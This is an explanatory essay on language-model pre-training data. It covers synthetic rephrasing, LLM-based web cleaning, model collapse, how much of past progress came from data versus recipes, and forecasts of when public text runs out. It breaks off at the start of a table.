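DatologyAI's BeyondWeb model matched the final score of the model trained on RedPajama after 23.2 billion tokens, which the company advertises as training 7.7 times faster. But DatologyAI made its synthetic text from a carefully selected part of the *DataComp-LM* corpus, while the question-and-answer rewrites started from RedPajama. Some of BeyondWeb's lead therefore comes from choosing better source pages.

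The 7.7-fold speed-up also leaves out the compute spent on rewriting. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so reading a page and writing a version of the same length takes about two thirds as much as training a model of the same size on the new text. If the rewriting model is as large as the model in training, and 40 percent of the tokens are synthetic, rewriting adds 0.4 × 2/3, or 27 percent, to the compute. The speed-up then falls to about 6. If the model in training has 70 billion parameters and the rewriting model has 8 billion, rewriting adds about 3 percent. The developer can also reuse the rewritten text in later runs.

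A small rewriting model seems to be enough. In smaller tests with 20 billion training tokens, BeyondWeb reports a score of 47.3 for training on text rewritten by a 1-billion-parameter model, 48.8 with a 3-billion-parameter rewriter and 49.2 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote better training text than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model gave no further gain. For Wikipedia-style rewrites, the largest model's text was consistently worse.

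### Where the gain comes from

Rewritten text could help because the rewriting model adds things it knows, because the new format is easier to learn from, or because varied wording does less harm than exact repetition. The most useful evidence is a set of BeyondWeb experiments with billion-parameter models. Nearly all of them started with 10 billion tokens of good web text and differed in the second 10 billion:

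| Second 10 billion tokens | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same good web text again | 45.5 |
| New web text of lower quality | 45.6 |
| New web text of good quality | 46.2 |
| A model's continuations of the good text | 46.2 |
| Summaries of the good text | 46.7 |
| Cosmopedia | 47.1 |
| Lower-quality web text, rephrased | 48.6 |
| The same good web text, rephrased | 49.2 |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4 |

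Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here, and the paper also gives 46.8 for both Cosmopedia and the summaries. But replacing the repeats with rephrased versions of the same pages gained 3.7 points on these benchmarks, while replacing them with new human text of the same quality gained 0.7. Avoiding repetition therefore explains little of the gain from rephrasing, at least in a run with only two passes.

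The rewriting model's own knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause either. When the researchers compared rewriting models from four families, the one with the lowest benchmark score, OLMo 2 7B, produced the best training text. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) uses a method that learns from the pre-training corpus itself how documents relate to one another, then writes new ones based on those relations. In runs of up to a trillion tokens with 3 billion parameters, this beat repeating the corpus and gave a significant fraction of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have given. The text generated by Kim and colleagues' ensemble also helped, although the ensemble had learned only from the original 200 million tokens.

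Still, the rewriting models in the BeyondWeb tests had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and their output could have included some information from that training. BeyondWeb raises this possibility for the continuations, which did as well as new web text.

That leaves format as the most likely main cause, though no single feature of it explains the whole gain. Summaries, which pack more information into each token, added 1.2 points. Conversational text may also help, because people mostly use language models by asking them questions, yet only about 3 or 4 percent of RedPajama is conversational. Raising that share to 50 percent with real forum posts, FAQs and transcripts added 0.9 points, and a 20 percent share was enough to get nearly all of that gain. The benchmarks are also sets of questions, so rephrased text may help partly by giving models practice with the test format.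 This would also help explain why Kang and colleagues, who measured loss on ordinary documents, saw no gain from rephrased text alone.

Variety probably matters more in long training runs. When *BeyondWeb* trained billion-parameter models for a trillion tokens, the gains from Cosmopedia and from question-and-answer rewrites leveled off, while the gains from BeyondWeb's more varied text kept growing. *BeyondWeb* attributes this difference to variety of style. But Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, and the run needed 400 billion synthetic tokens, so the model trained on it about 15 times. Overfitting to the repeated text could have caused much of Cosmopedia's plateau.

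A developer who wants many more tokens from a small corpus has to rewrite each page repeatedly. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) studies how loss changes with the number of rewrites. Its average web document has 1,243 tokens, and the average Wikipedia-style rewrite has 708. At those lengths, one rewrite per page enlarges the corpus by 57 percent, and making it ten times larger takes about 16 rewrites per page. With that many rewrites, the versions of a page may become very similar. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) presents a method for this problem. It trains the model until its loss stops falling, adjusts the text generator to produce what would be most informative for the model at that point, and rewrites the same corpus again.

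### Cleaning the web with a language model

A developer can also gain tokens by extracting good text from pages that cruder filters reject. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) introduced a method that replaces both the program that extracts text from HTML and the filter that follows it. A language model receives the raw HTML and a written description of what useful training text looks like, then either turns the page into training text or discards it.

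This method produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as the *DataComp-LM* pipeline, and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's, from the same pool of Common Crawl pages. At 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters, models trained on its text also had a lower loss than those trained on either alternative, by up to 12.9 percent. Liang measures loss in bits per byte of text, so the way a model divides text into tokens doesn't affect the comparison. For comparison, the published Chinchilla constants imply that doubling a billion-parameter model's training data from 20 billion to 40 billion tokens lowers its loss by about 4 percent.

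Running a large model over the whole web would take a great deal of compute, so Liang trained a series of small programs to imitate it: a simple word-based classifier and two neural networks with 26 million and 68 million parameters. Together they are about 85 times smaller than an 8-billion-parameter model. They made the same decision as the large model to keep or discard a page 94.6 percent of the time. Surprisingly for an imitation, they also lowered the best loss by a further 5.3 to 9.1 percent for the two larger model sizes. One possible reason is that smaller programs can process many more pages. Liang used them to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens, which is 4.5 times the size of the *DataComp-LM* corpus and large enough for a single-pass training run as long as Llama 3's.

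Minhas and Nigam (2026), in *Pulpie*, describe a similar tool from their company, Feyn, a 210-million-parameter model that labels each block of a web page as content or clutter. They put the cost of cleaning a billion pages at $7,900, compared with $159,000 for a leading 600-million-parameter model that writes out its answer more slowly. At those rates, cleaning the 252.6 billion documents that the *Olmo 3* developers started with would cost about $2 million with Feyn's model or $40 million with the other, and an 8-billion-parameter model would cost far more.

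Atlantic-CC is good evidence that stricter selection isn't the only way to improve a corpus, since the number of tokens rose while the loss fell. It is less certain how much better each token is. With a fixed pool, the method that yields the most text also requires the least repetition in a long training run, and this alone can lower the loss. Loss may also understate the benefit of the *DataComp-LM* filter, as in Mohri and colleagues' comparison. Comparing benchmark results at an equal number of unique tokens would separate these effects.

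### Model collapse

If models learn from text that earlier models wrote, errors could build up from one generation to the next. Shumailov and colleagues named this model collapse in a 2023 paper and published further work on it in 2024. Rare content disappears first. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and that each generation of models writes 1,000 documents that reflect the frequencies in its own training text. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the first generation's documents mentions the fact, and about a 73 percent chance that it has disappeared by the fifth generation. Once it has disappeared, later models cannot recover it.

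This happens when each generation trains only on the output of the last. The standard reply is that developers can keep the real data and add synthetic data to it. A simple calculation illustrates the difference. Let each generation estimate an average from a set of examples and then produce an equally large set of new examples around its estimate. Each new set adds a random error with variance v. If the new set replaces the old one, the errors add up, and after t generations the variance is

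t × v

which grows without limit. If every set stays in the pool, the newest is only one part in t, so its error counts for 1/t as much and adds only v/t² to the variance. The total is

v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds 1.65v, however many generations follow. The rare fact also survives, because the documents that mention it remain in the pool, although they make up a shrinking share of it.

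The calculation doesn't cover a stronger claim made by some theorists, that training can suffer in a single round even if only 1 percent of the data is synthetic. Kang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues that reports this result. The theory in that work concerns simplified models such as regression, and its language-model test used a 124-million-parameter model and a set of children's stories. Mixing in rephrased text lowered the loss in Kang and colleagues' much larger experiments, which counts against the claim as a general rule.

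They regard the poor results from generated textbooks as consistent with collapse. But a model trained only on textbooks would probably be bad at predicting court opinions and film subtitles even if people had written them all. A fairer test would compare generated textbooks with human-written ones.

Current practice resembles the safe case more than the experiments that produce collapse. Developers mostly rephrase real pages, so the facts come from outside the model, and they also train on a large amount of original text. NVIDIA's current pipeline, documented in *Nemotron-CC Data Curation*, extracts, deduplicates and scores real pages, then generates synthetic text as the last step.

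The separation between real and synthetic text is weakening, though. Su and colleagues describe a "flywheel" in which better models repeatedly write better training data for the next models. Web crawls now also contain pages that models wrote, usually without a label, and a developer who rephrases such a page is already producing second-generation synthetic text. Older crawls remain available, which limits the damage for anything people wrote before about 2023, but they don't contain facts about later events.

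Average loss is also a poor way to detect this kind of damage. A fact that appears in one document in a million contributes almost nothing to the average, so a corpus could lose many such facts while its measured quality improved. Developers could check for this by testing models trained on the original pages and models trained on the rewritten ones on rare facts from the originals.

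## How much of past pre-training progress came from better data?

Newer models perform better than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. Some of that gain comes from better text. The rest comes from the model recipe, which includes the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's weights to reduce its errors) and settings such as the learning rate. Forecasters have often called the whole gain "algorithmic progress".

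*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress came from improvements in training data. Its main example is Qwen3, whose architecture and training setup are almost identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 is far better, and Millidge attributes this almost entirely to its training text, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people test models on. The essay has no measurements, but Millidge proposes an experiment that would train an old recipe and a new one, each on old and new text, with the same compute.

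### Why the credit is hard to divide

Researchers usually express progress as a compute multiplier, the number of times more compute the old method would need to match the new one, but it is hard to decide what counts as a match. Loss on a fixed text works for comparing two recipes trained on the same corpus. When the corpora differ, it favors the one that looks more like the test text. OpenAI, for example, published the loss of 13 of its models on held-out text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Better recipes or more compute could have caused the change, but so could training on more code similar to the test text.

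Benchmark scores are closer to what people want from a model, but they are noisy, and they favor text that resembles the questions. The BETR filter's multiplier, for example, varied widely from test to test. Loss and benchmark scores can also rank models differently. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, notes that loss on held-out training text poorly predicted how models would rank on benchmarks.

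### Seven recipes crossed with seven corpora

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran an experiment much like Millidge's and published it in September 2026 as *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe and one public corpus to represent the state of open knowledge. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

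Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used held-out loss on the training corpus to find the best one. Every run used the same tokenizer and context length. They then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different text.

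At 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 corpus gave a multiplier of 12.0, so training on the newer text matched the old result with about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave a multiplier of 3.7, so the newer recipe needed about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations to match the old result.

Patel and Han also trained models on all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Adding one number for the recipe to one number for the corpus explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. The other 12 percent includes both noise and any interaction between recipe and corpus. They conclude that gains from better recipes and gains from better corpora are mostly independent, so a developer doesn't need a particular corpus to benefit from a better recipe.

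Patel and Han found that data improved by a factor of 1.51 a year and recipes by 1.24. If these gains multiplied, the total would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 over six years, which is 1.88 a year. But they give 1.57 a year for the two together, or about 15 over six years. They calculated the 1.57 by comparing the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus directly with the 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus, and the combination reduced compute by a factor about a third as large as the separate gains would suggest.

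Additive scores don't rule this out. If scores rise faster with compute for the newer combination, a given lead in points corresponds to a smaller saving in compute. But it does make the split between data and recipes less definite than it appears from the figures of 12.0 and 3.7. Suppose that Patel and Han measured each separate gain with the other component left at its 2019 version. Switching the corpus first would then give a factor of 12, leaving only about 1.2 for the recipe. Switching the recipe first would give 3.7 and leave about 4 for the corpus. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92 percent of the combined gain if the corpus is switched first and 52 percent if the recipe is switched first.

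Other work has also found that gains overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested recipe changes one at a time on very small models. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but making the changes together gave only 7.9. Text and architecture may also interact. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that stronger data makes comparisons between architectures more meaningful, because models learn more skills within the same budget.

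The error bars on the recipe figure are also too narrow, as Patel and Han acknowledge, because they could tune only a few settings. Benchmark scores were sometimes misleading too. The GPT-NeoX recipe scored below the GPT-2 recipe at the largest budget, despite its lower held-out loss on FineWeb-Edu.

### Was the newer text better, or was there just more of it?

OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, while recent web corpora have trillions, so "data progress" could mean more text, better text or both. The table shows how much text a training run would need at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

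| Compute (operations) | Parameters | Training tokens | Passes over OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 290 million | 5.8 billion | 0.6 |
| 10²¹ | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 6.4 |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 580 billion | 64 |

Even the largest runs in the experiment would have used less than two thirds of the 2019 corpus. They would have exhausted it only if the best ratio had been above about 49 tokens per parameter, and even then a second pass over the data would have done little harm to performance. The size of the newer corpora is therefore very unlikely to have contributed directly to the 12-fold gain. It probably helped indirectly, because a developer who starts with far more web pages can filter them much more selectively.

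In large runs, the old corpus would produce much worse models than newer text, however good its text was, because it is too small. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues implies that 9 billion tokens, however often they are repeated, are worth at most about 148 billion fresh ones, a hundredth of what Llama 3 trained on. The 12-fold figure is therefore an estimate of what better text contributed, including a better match to the tests, and it leaves out most of what additional text contributed.

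The Pile, for example, is much larger and more varied than OpenWebText, with patents, legal opinions and computer code, but it did much worse in this experiment. Patel and Han suggest that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test on programming or law could have ranked the two corpora differently. Patel and Han also expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs. The Pile's multiplier is less certain than most because they had to extrapolate to get it.

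### Older estimates could not separate the two

The best-known estimate of overall progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They trained no new models for it. They collected published and new test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measured on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an old standard collection of text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the effective number of parameters and tokens grows exponentially with the year:

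N_eff = N × e^(a × years), D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

Here a and b are the yearly rates at which developers got better at using parameters and data. From these rates, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it accounted for more of the total progress.

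Better data raises b, but so does a recipe that extracts more from the same text. Ho and colleagues state that their method can't separate the two effects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that the split between a and b is also unstable. The main fit attributed most of the gain to data efficiency, but small changes to the fitting sometimes shifted most of it to parameter efficiency.

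The total is also uncertain. After an update to the data, Epoch AI puts the interval at 1.5 to 64 times a year. One reason for the uncertainty is that the method treats all developers as equally skilled in any given year. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the fit can attribute gains from compute to the passage of time, or the reverse.

Patel and Han's combined estimate of 1.57× a year is at the bottom of that interval. Over six years, it compounds to 15×, while 2.8× a year compounds to nearly 500×. They say their figure differs because they ignored better tokenizers, used short contexts, and measured benchmark scores instead of loss, and that they may also have missed gains that appear only in larger runs.

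### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the factor of 22,000. The individual recipe changes they tested on small models accounted for a factor of less than 10. They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, at a range of sizes. The loss above the floor fell with compute C as C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM.

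The Transformer's multiplier grows with compute because the exponents differ. When the Transformer gets 10 times more compute, the LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times more, to match it, so the multiplier grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. At the budgets typical of 2023, the extrapolated gain from switching to the Transformer was 352-fold.

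Switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's for dividing compute between parameters and tokens contributed another factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale. With some smaller changes, the combined factor was 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88 percent of this on a logarithmic scale.

That leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. This remainder doesn't measure better data, though some readers have taken it that way. Gundlach and colleagues tested no datasets, and they list better tokenizers, many small innovations and errors in their own exponents as other possible explanations. The errors in the exponents could have a large effect. The biggest Transformer in their scaling runs had 29 million parameters, and changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even if the curves are anchored to measured results.

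### What small runs miss

Patel and Han's comparison excludes the two largest scale-dependent changes, so their use of small runs does not imply that they missed a huge contribution from recipes. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers happened before their starting point, GPT-2, and they removed the gain from Chinchilla's rule by picking the best model size for every combination.

The evidence of scale dependence is weaker for later changes. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a Transformer with four components reverted to older versions. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so its disadvantage would grow by only about 11 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. If Patel and Han's recipe gain grew at that rate, it would rise from 3.7 at 10¹⁹ operations to about 7 at 10²⁵, still short of 12. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*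 counts many more past improvements as scale-dependent. These may include mixtures of experts, which neither experiment tested.

Patel and Han mainly caution that compute multipliers measured on small models miss what they think was the main value of recipe research, which was making very large training runs possible at all. As models, contexts and clusters of chips grow, corrections can explode or vanish, and memory can run out. Many recipe changes exist to prevent these failures, but they add almost nothing to a multiplier measured on small models, because the old recipe still works at that size. At a size where the old recipe breaks down, no amount of extra compute would make it match the new one, so the multiplier would have no finite value.

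When Yandex's team, for example, used the settings that scaling laws had predicted for its mixture-of-experts model, some of the model's internal values grew unstably, and the team had to add a separate mechanism to control them.

Small runs may also overstate the value of better data, as Patel and Han acknowledge. They note that small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, and that a frontier developer who filtered as strictly would have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. Similarly, the Yandex report found that data augmentation methods that had worked in short runs needed substantial revision before they helped in full-scale pre-training.

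Better text still has an advantage in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite the *DataComp-LM* experiments, which used 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. Most older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency, but the project's own corpus had a claimed tenfold gain. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the developer's old and new data on a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. The new data gave better results on every group of benchmarks, with the largest gains in code and mathematics. This fits Millidge's view that much data progress consists of tailoring text to particular skills.

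### An estimate that favors recipes

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, points the other way. People compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on FineWeb as quickly as possible. Since the text stays the same, any gain comes from the training recipe or from faster software. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates the improvement since GPT-2 at about 1.6 times a year, or roughly 30-fold from 2019 to 2026. Nearly all of it came from needing fewer operations.

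Gundlach estimates data's contribution from the researcher Andrej Karpathy's attempts to reproduce GPT-2. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, compared with perhaps 100 billion for the original. That suggests a three- to fourfold reduction in tokens, but the original was trained on the same text about ten times, and its developers did not know Chinchilla's rule. Gundlach guesses that better text of the same size would account for a factor of 2 to 4.

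A 30-fold gain from recipes and a 2- to 4-fold gain from data reverse Patel and Han's ranking, which put data ahead of recipes. The 30-fold figure is probably too high for general use, because contestants tune everything to one loss target at one model size, and the contest's founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. But Patel and Han's 3.7-fold figure for recipes may be too low, since they used only one published recipe a year and did not look for the best available.

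The answer also depends on the test. The speedrun measures loss on ordinary web text, while Patel and Han used exam-style questions, which suit corpora filtered for educational value. Gundlach is more willing to believe that data drove progress on specialized benchmarks. A reasonable reading is that better text contributed more than recipes to scores on knowledge questions at small scale, but that nobody has shown the same for language modeling in general or for the largest models.

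Synthetic data also makes it harder to measure how much progress came from better data. When a large model writes training text for a smaller one, analysts usually count only the smaller model's compute, so some of the apparent gain from data comes from compute used earlier on the larger model. Epoch AI thinks synthetic data is the best argument for crediting data with most of the recent progress. Patel and Han did not investigate it.

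### The experiment that would settle it

Patel and Han call for repeating their experiment at larger scale, which would show directly whether the gain from data shrinks and the gain from recipes grows. Training models with the oldest and newest recipes on both the oldest and newest corpora, at several budgets up to 10²² operations or more, would show both the trends and the overlap without running all 49 combinations. A large developer could afford this, since each of Yandex's test configurations, with about 3 billion active parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, took about 3.6 × 10²² operations.

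At that scale, OpenWebText would run out, and the experiment would have to separate the effect of size from the effect of quality. It could do this by adding a third corpus, a random 9-billion-token sample of the 2025 text. Comparing the sample with OpenWebText would measure the effect of quality, and comparing it with the full 2025 corpus would measure the effect of size. Testing on code, conversation and plain web text as well as exam questions would show how much of the gain is specific to the benchmarks.

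AI companies may already hold much of this evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests that they publish how their newest methods perform with an earlier year's compute, so that growth in compute doesn't inflate the measured gain. If they reported the effects of new text and new recipes separately, outsiders could estimate how much each contributed at the scale where it matters most.

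## What does the evidence imply for forecasts of AI capability?

Forecasting AI capability requires an assumption about the supply of training text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how much usable public text exists and when developers would use it up.

"Will We Run Out of Data?" (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that the indexed web has about 250 billion pages and 510 trillion tokens, by comparing the number of results a search engine returns for common words with the frequency of those words in a sample of web pages. It assumes that 10 to 40 percent of this text is good enough to train on, and that training on it repeatedly makes it worth three to five times as many tokens. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If past trends continue, a single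 training run will need the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or a little earlier if developers overtrain their models.

A 2022 version of the paper treated books, papers and other trusted sources as a separate stock and predicted that developers would exhaust it before 2026. By 2024, filtered web text had turned out to be about as useful as those sources, and experiments had shown that repeating text a few times in training does little harm, so the updated paper gives a later date.

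The 300 trillion figure already includes the benefit of training on the same text more than once. At about four passes, it corresponds to some 75 trillion unique tokens, which is still three times as many as the Marin project's deduplicated corpus contains.

### How much text a training run needs

Compute is about six operations per parameter per token, so a run with compute C and r tokens per parameter needs

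D = √(r × C/6)

tokens. The table gives the result for Chinchilla's ratio of 20 and for 600, the ratio that Mohri and colleagues took from DeepSeek V4.

| Compute (operations) | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | Tokens needed at 600 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 224 trillion |
| 10²⁸ | 183 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 10²⁹ | 577 trillion | 3,162 trillion |

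A training run with 20 tokens per parameter needs about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations to reach 300 trillion tokens. With 600 tokens per parameter, it needs 9 × 10²⁶, less than twice the 5 × 10²⁶ that Mohri and colleagues give for the largest existing runs. The degree of overtraining therefore affects the date at which runs reach 300 trillion tokens more than any plausible error in the compute forecast does.

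Neither input is well known. Patel and Han say that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained, or 2,000 tokens per parameter. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations at that ratio would need about 410 trillion tokens, more than the whole stock. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, far below outside estimates. Anthropic may therefore need fewer tokens than the middle rows suggest.

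We can turn the table into dates by assuming that the largest runs grow from 5 × 10²⁶ operations in late 2026 to 10²⁹ in late 2030, in line with the forecast that Mohri and colleagues cite. Compute then grows about 3.8-fold a year and the need for tokens about 1.9-fold. At 20 tokens per parameter, demand passes the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens in late 2029. At 600 tokens per parameter, it does so in the spring of 2027. The uncertainty in the stock estimate could move either date almost two years earlier or later.

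### What moves the date

Demand for training data roughly doubles each year, so anything that doubles the supply delays the point when demand exceeds it by about one year. The table shows some examples, and its first two rows use the repetition formula from Muennighoff and colleagues.

| Change | Effect on supply | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| One pass instead of four | 0.27 times | 2 years earlier |
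| Sixteen passes instead of four | 2.8 times | 1.6 years later |
| A filter that keeps half as much | 0.5 times | 1 year earlier |
| 30 percent of training tokens synthetic | 1.4 times | 6 months later |
| 60 percent synthetic | 2.5 times | 1.4 years later |

The row for sixteen passes is optimistic because the formula leaves out overfitting. The row for a stricter filter is pessimistic because it does not account for any improvement in the remaining text. Dropping the filter would add many tokens, but Mohri and colleagues estimate that this would not be worthwhile until training uses about 10³⁰ operations.

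Each of these delays the shortage only once. A developer who moves to 30 percent synthetic text gains six months, and has to raise the share again to gain more. To avoid a shortage indefinitely, developers would need a source that grows as fast as demand. Synthetic text might be one, but nobody has shown that its value keeps up with its volume over so many doublings.

### What a shortage would cost

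A developer who runs short of fresh text can still use more compute by training a larger model. With 10²⁹ operations and 20 tokens per parameter, the developer would train a model with 29 trillion parameters on 577 trillion tokens. If only 300 trillion tokens were available, the same compute would train a model with 56 trillion parameters. Its loss would be only about 0.0002 nats higher under the refitted Chinchilla constants.

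But the larger model would take twice as much compute to run. The difference is much greater for a developer who wants a small model. At 600 tokens per parameter, the 10²⁹ run would produce a model with 5.3 trillion parameters. If the developer keeps that size but stops at 300 trillion tokens, the loss rises by about 0.006 nats, which increases the part of the loss above the floor by a quarter. Using the rest of the compute to train a larger model would avoid this increase, but the model would take ten times as much compute to run.

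So a data shortage would probably first raise the cost of running models, and a sudden halt in progress is much less likely. These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to, and they treat all 300 trillion effective tokens as new data. Even so, forecasts that treat the exhaustion date as the end of pre-training progress need further justification.

### The plateau people expected in 2024

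In late 2024 many people thought that progress from scaling up pre-training had already ended. The press reported that new models had improved less than their developers hoped, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pre-training as people knew it would end because there is only one internet.

OpenAI has since published data that can be used to check this. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of the company's models on held-out code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for recent models. This means that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent on average, GPT-4 gave it 40 percent, and recent models give it more than 45 percent.

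The prediction was partly right. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, reached about 0.876, so a bigger run could still lower the loss when it was common to say that pre-training had hit a wall. The loss has dropped quickly since GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026) takes this record as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

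The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain reported for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, depends on how one draws the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten. Whatever the factor, no forecast should extend the new trend very far. If loss on code fell by 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.8 to zero in about five years, which is impossible because code is not perfectly predictable.

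Capability growth sped up midway through the period when OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. A forecaster who correctly predicted flat loss in 2024 and 2025 would have been badly wrong to conclude that capability would stall.

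### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

The least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of research and compute to use. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied everything it had learned, and then used compute for which it had previously lacked a working recipe. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is long enough for another large training run, since outsiders usually say one takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but treats it as the default explanation unless another is shown to be better.

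Anthropic's record gives some support to the idea of a backlog at OpenAI. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A backlog at OpenAI would produce a sharper break there, whereas an industry-wide change in data or research methods should have produced similar breaks at both companies. But the backlog would not explain why Anthropic sped up at all, so something else probably contributed.

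One possible reason for faster progress is that AI is doing more of the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that extra research labor from AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. More code in OpenAI's training text may also have contributed.

Part of the pattern could come from the measurement, as Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. He also notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer needed 5 percent fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicted the code equally well would have a loss per token about 5 percent higher. That would hide an improvement of about 0.045, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The flat stretch might then have been less flat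 than it looks, and the later acceleration smaller.

Even a perfect measurement would not separate better data from more compute or better recipes. The developer chooses N parameters and D tokens under the limit 6 × N × D = C. If better text makes each token worth m ordinary ones, the loss depends on N and m × D, and the limit becomes

6 × N × (m × D) = m × C

This is the same problem with m times the compute. As long as fresh text is plentiful, the two changes lower the loss by exactly the same amount.

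Suppose the loss floor for OpenAI's code is 0.5. By the refitted Chinchilla exponents, lowering the loss from 0.9 to 0.8 then takes about five times as much compute, text five times as useful per token, or any mixture of gains that multiplies to five. If the floor is 0.7, the same drop takes a combined gain of about 50 times. OpenAI has published neither the floor nor the compute. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That would remove compute as an unknown, but the remaining improvement would still combine the effects of data and training recipes.

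### Why loss alone misleads

Pachocki wants developers to use loss, among other measures, to set common limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how capable a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress.

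oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures. The losses come from OpenAI's record, and the capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's held-out code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
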